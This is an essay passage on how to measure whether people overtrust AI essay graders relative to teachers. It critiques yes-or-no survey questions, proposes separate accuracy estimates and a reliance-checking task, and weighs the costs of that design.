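Suppose four people each estimate how many scripts in 100 an AI grader would correctly pass or fail, and how many a teacher would. Their schools have measured both figures, using a panel's decision as the standard. Two of the four, A and B, give identical answers but work at different schools.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the AI is right on | 80 | 80 | 95 | 65 |
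| Believes a teacher is right on | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Believed advantage of the AI | 10 | 10 | 25 | −5 |
| Measured for the AI | 60 | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| Measured for a teacher | 65 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Measured advantage of the AI | −5 | 10 | 10 | −25 |
| Believed minus measured advantage | 15 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The last row is the size of the overtrust relative to human judges:

relative overtrust = (believed AI − believed teacher) − (measured AI − measured teacher).

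A and B would both answer yes to the comparative accuracy question. A overestimates the AI's advantage over a teacher by 15 points. B estimates the advantage correctly, because B underrates both the AI and teachers by five points. No analysis of the two answers could tell A and B apart, because they differ only in their schools' software and staff.

C also answers yes, correctly, but believes the AI's lead over a teacher is two and a half times its actual size. D correctly answers no but has the largest overtrust of the four, believing its AI grader is nearly as good as a teacher when it is about as good as a coin toss. The yes-or-no question would therefore show that C and D are right about which grader is more accurate, but not that both overestimate the AI's accuracy.

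The measured figures are uncertain too. If A's school had tested the AI and a teacher on only 100 scripts, and their errors were independent, the measured advantage of −5 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The true advantage could plausibly be anything from −18 to 8 points. A's belief in a ten-point advantage would be just outside that range, so calling it overtrust would be reasonable but far from certain.

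Most schools have not measured whether the AI is more accurate than their teachers. A respondent at one of these schools who is certain that the AI is ten points more accurate is going beyond the evidence, but one who offers that figure as a guess is not. Both would answer yes to the question, so the answer alone cannot show which respondent is overconfident.

### What follows from a yes or a no

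A yes shows only that the person believes the AI they had in mind is more accurate than the teacher they had in mind. If the survey named both and someone has measured their accuracy, a researcher can also tell whether that belief is correct. The answer alone doesn't show that the person will follow the AI more than they would follow a colleague.

In an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among those who knew that they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Among those who knew, people who agreed more with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs" changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). Such answers may therefore predict who will defer more to an AI, but they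 don't show that people defer more when they know the advice comes from one.

Answers comparing AI with people may therefore help predict whom an AI will influence most, but they don't show whether it influences them more than a person would. Even that prediction is doubtful in this case, because Ballot and colleagues collected the answers after the debate, when people the chatbot had persuaded had a reason to think well of AI.

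People may also agree because they tend to give generous ratings. Jung, Piercy and Spence (*Normalizing AI*, 2026) showed 233 people a short news claim from either a journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the claim as more accurate, but on average, ratings did not differ significantly between the two sources. A difference appeared only among the strongest believers, in a post hoc analysis.

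A "no" shows even less than a "yes". The respondent may think teachers are more accurate, think the two are equally accurate, have no idea, or be using the answer to object to AI marking on principle.

People who answer no may still miss the AI's mistakes. To catch one, a teacher has to look at the script, notice that the mark is wrong and then change it. A general belief about accuracy affects whether the teacher looks, but hardly affects whether they notice an error. If an AI marks 20 scripts in 100 wrongly, and a teacher who thinks poorly of it overrules 30 of its marks without knowing which are wrong, the teacher will on average catch six errors and overturn 24 correct marks. A colleague who admires the software but reads every script to write comments on it might easily catch 15 errors.

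Someone who answers no may still hardly check the AI's scores, because they may think it good enough for a weekly quiz even if teachers are more accurate. Both the Greek teachers and the pilots in the false-fire simulation were more cautious in their questionnaire answers than in their decisions.

### A better set of questions

The worked example suggests a remedy, which is to ask for the two estimates separately and to fill in the blanks for the respondent. A school that uses software to mark its history essays might word it like this:

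> These questions are about the software that gave first marks to our Year 9 history essays last term. Imagine 100 of those essays, and a panel of three experienced history teachers who have agreed whether each should pass.
>
> On how many of the 100 would the software's decision match the panel's? (Number, or "don't know")
>
> On how many would the decision of one history teacher at this school, marking alone, match the panel's? (Number, or "don't know")

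This wording specifies the system, the task, the teacher and the standard. It avoids the word "accurate", so respondents do not have to agree on what it means. For marks out of ten, the school could replace "match" with "come within one mark of".

Separate estimates of the AI's accuracy and a teacher's accuracy show which one the respondent rates higher and by how much. They also let researchers distinguish someone who thinks highly of AI from someone who thinks badly of teachers. A school worried about how its own staff will use the software could ask respondents to estimate the accuracy of their own marking as well.

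A "don't know" option keeps guesses out of the results. When the Bar-Ilan students chose how they would like their work assessed, they could answer that they had no preference. Of the 107 who answered both before and after the third exercise, 19 chose that option at least once. Without it, they would have had to pick a side. But people who do have an opinion may also choose it to finish sooner, so researchers should report the share who choose it alongside the estimates.

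Half the respondents should estimate the software's accuracy first and half the teacher's, because the first estimate may anchor the second. Suppose respondents believe, on average, that the software is 12 points more accurate when they estimate it first, but only 6 points more accurate when they estimate the teacher first. The order then makes a difference of 6 points, and the researcher can report the average of 9. If everyone answered in the same order, the researcher couldn't tell how much the order had affected the result.

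The estimates mean little without measured accuracy on the same essays for comparison. A panel should mark a random sample without seeing the software's decisions, and a teacher who is not on the panel should mark the same sample alone.

*Human or AI?* (2025) used another check, which needs no estimates. For each of ten samples of students' design-thinking work, teachers saw three anonymous scores, one from a teaching assistant, one from an AI and one hybrid, and picked the one they agreed with most. They favoured the teaching assistant's score on six samples and the AI's on four. The check relies on teachers' own opinions, so it cannot show which score was correct. But it would reveal a teacher who has a low opinion of AI marking yet keeps choosing the AI's scores when they are unlabelled.

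Measuring reliance requires a grading task, which none of these questions provides. Teachers could check the existing marks on 20 old scripts, where 14 marks are right, three are too harsh and three are too lenient. The software would label each mark at random as coming from the AI grader or from a colleague. A separate group would mark the same scripts without seeing any marks, to show how many of the same errors teachers would make unaided.

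For each label, the researcher would count how many wrong marks teachers left alone and how many right marks they changed. Without the second count, a teacher who changed every mark would look like a perfect checker. Including both harsh and lenient errors would show whether an AI label makes teachers defer or only makes them stricter, which the Greek experiment left unclear.

The estimates and the task together can test whether overrating the AI contributes to deference, which neither can test alone. If the teachers who most overrate the AI also leave the most AI-labelled errors uncorrected, but correct errors labelled as a colleague's as often as other teachers do, their belief about the AI is probably part of the cause. If they leave errors uncorrected equally often under both labels, hurry or anchoring is a better explanation, and correcting their opinion of the AI would achieve little.

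A teacher who has just found six wrong marks will estimate the software's accuracy as lower, and one who has just estimated its error rate may check its marks more carefully. Collecting the estimates a few weeks before the task reduces both effects.

### What the better design costs

The questions add about a minute to a survey, but measuring accuracy takes much longer. At A's school, reducing the margin of error on the gap between the AI and a teacher from 13 points to 5 would take about 720 scripts. If each member of a three-person panel spends ten minutes on a script, the panel would need about 360 hours in total. The result also goes out of date quickly, because a software update can change how an AI marks, as Sunkavalli found between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Work with a fixed answer key would take far less time to check, but teachers and software disagree least on that work.

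The grading task needs many teachers. Suppose teachers leave 50% of errors uncorrected when the marks are labelled as the AI's and 40% when they are labelled as a colleague's. Detecting that difference takes roughly 385 wrong marks under each label. If each teacher sees three under each label, the study needs about 130 teachers for an hour or more each. Six errors in 20 is also far more than a school would accept from real software, and some teachers will become suspicious. A more realistic error rate would need many more scripts. The researchers would have to mislead teachers about where the marks came from and explain this afterwards, and they should use only old scripts so that no pupil's result depends on the experiment.

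Many people asked for numerical estimates of accuracy have a sense of which of two markers is better but no numbers in mind, so they write down 80 or 90 because they have to enter something. The difference between two such guesses is even less precise. Averages over hundreds of respondents can still be useful, but a ten-point gap is weak grounds for labelling an individual teacher as overtrusting.

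The simple question is still worth asking for some purposes. It takes seconds to answer and suits a large survey of the public, most of whom have never used an AI grader and could not estimate its accuracy. It is also enough when the belief matters whether or not it is correct, as when an education ministry wants to know whether parents will accept AI marks. However, the share who answer yes does not show how many people trust AI too much.

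Even a one-line question can name the software and the kind of work, and offer "about the same" and "don't know" as answers. These changes have no drawback in a new survey. In a survey that has run for years, they would break the comparison with earlier results, so the researchers could ask a random half of respondents the old question and the rest the new one for a year, and measure how much the wording affects the answers.
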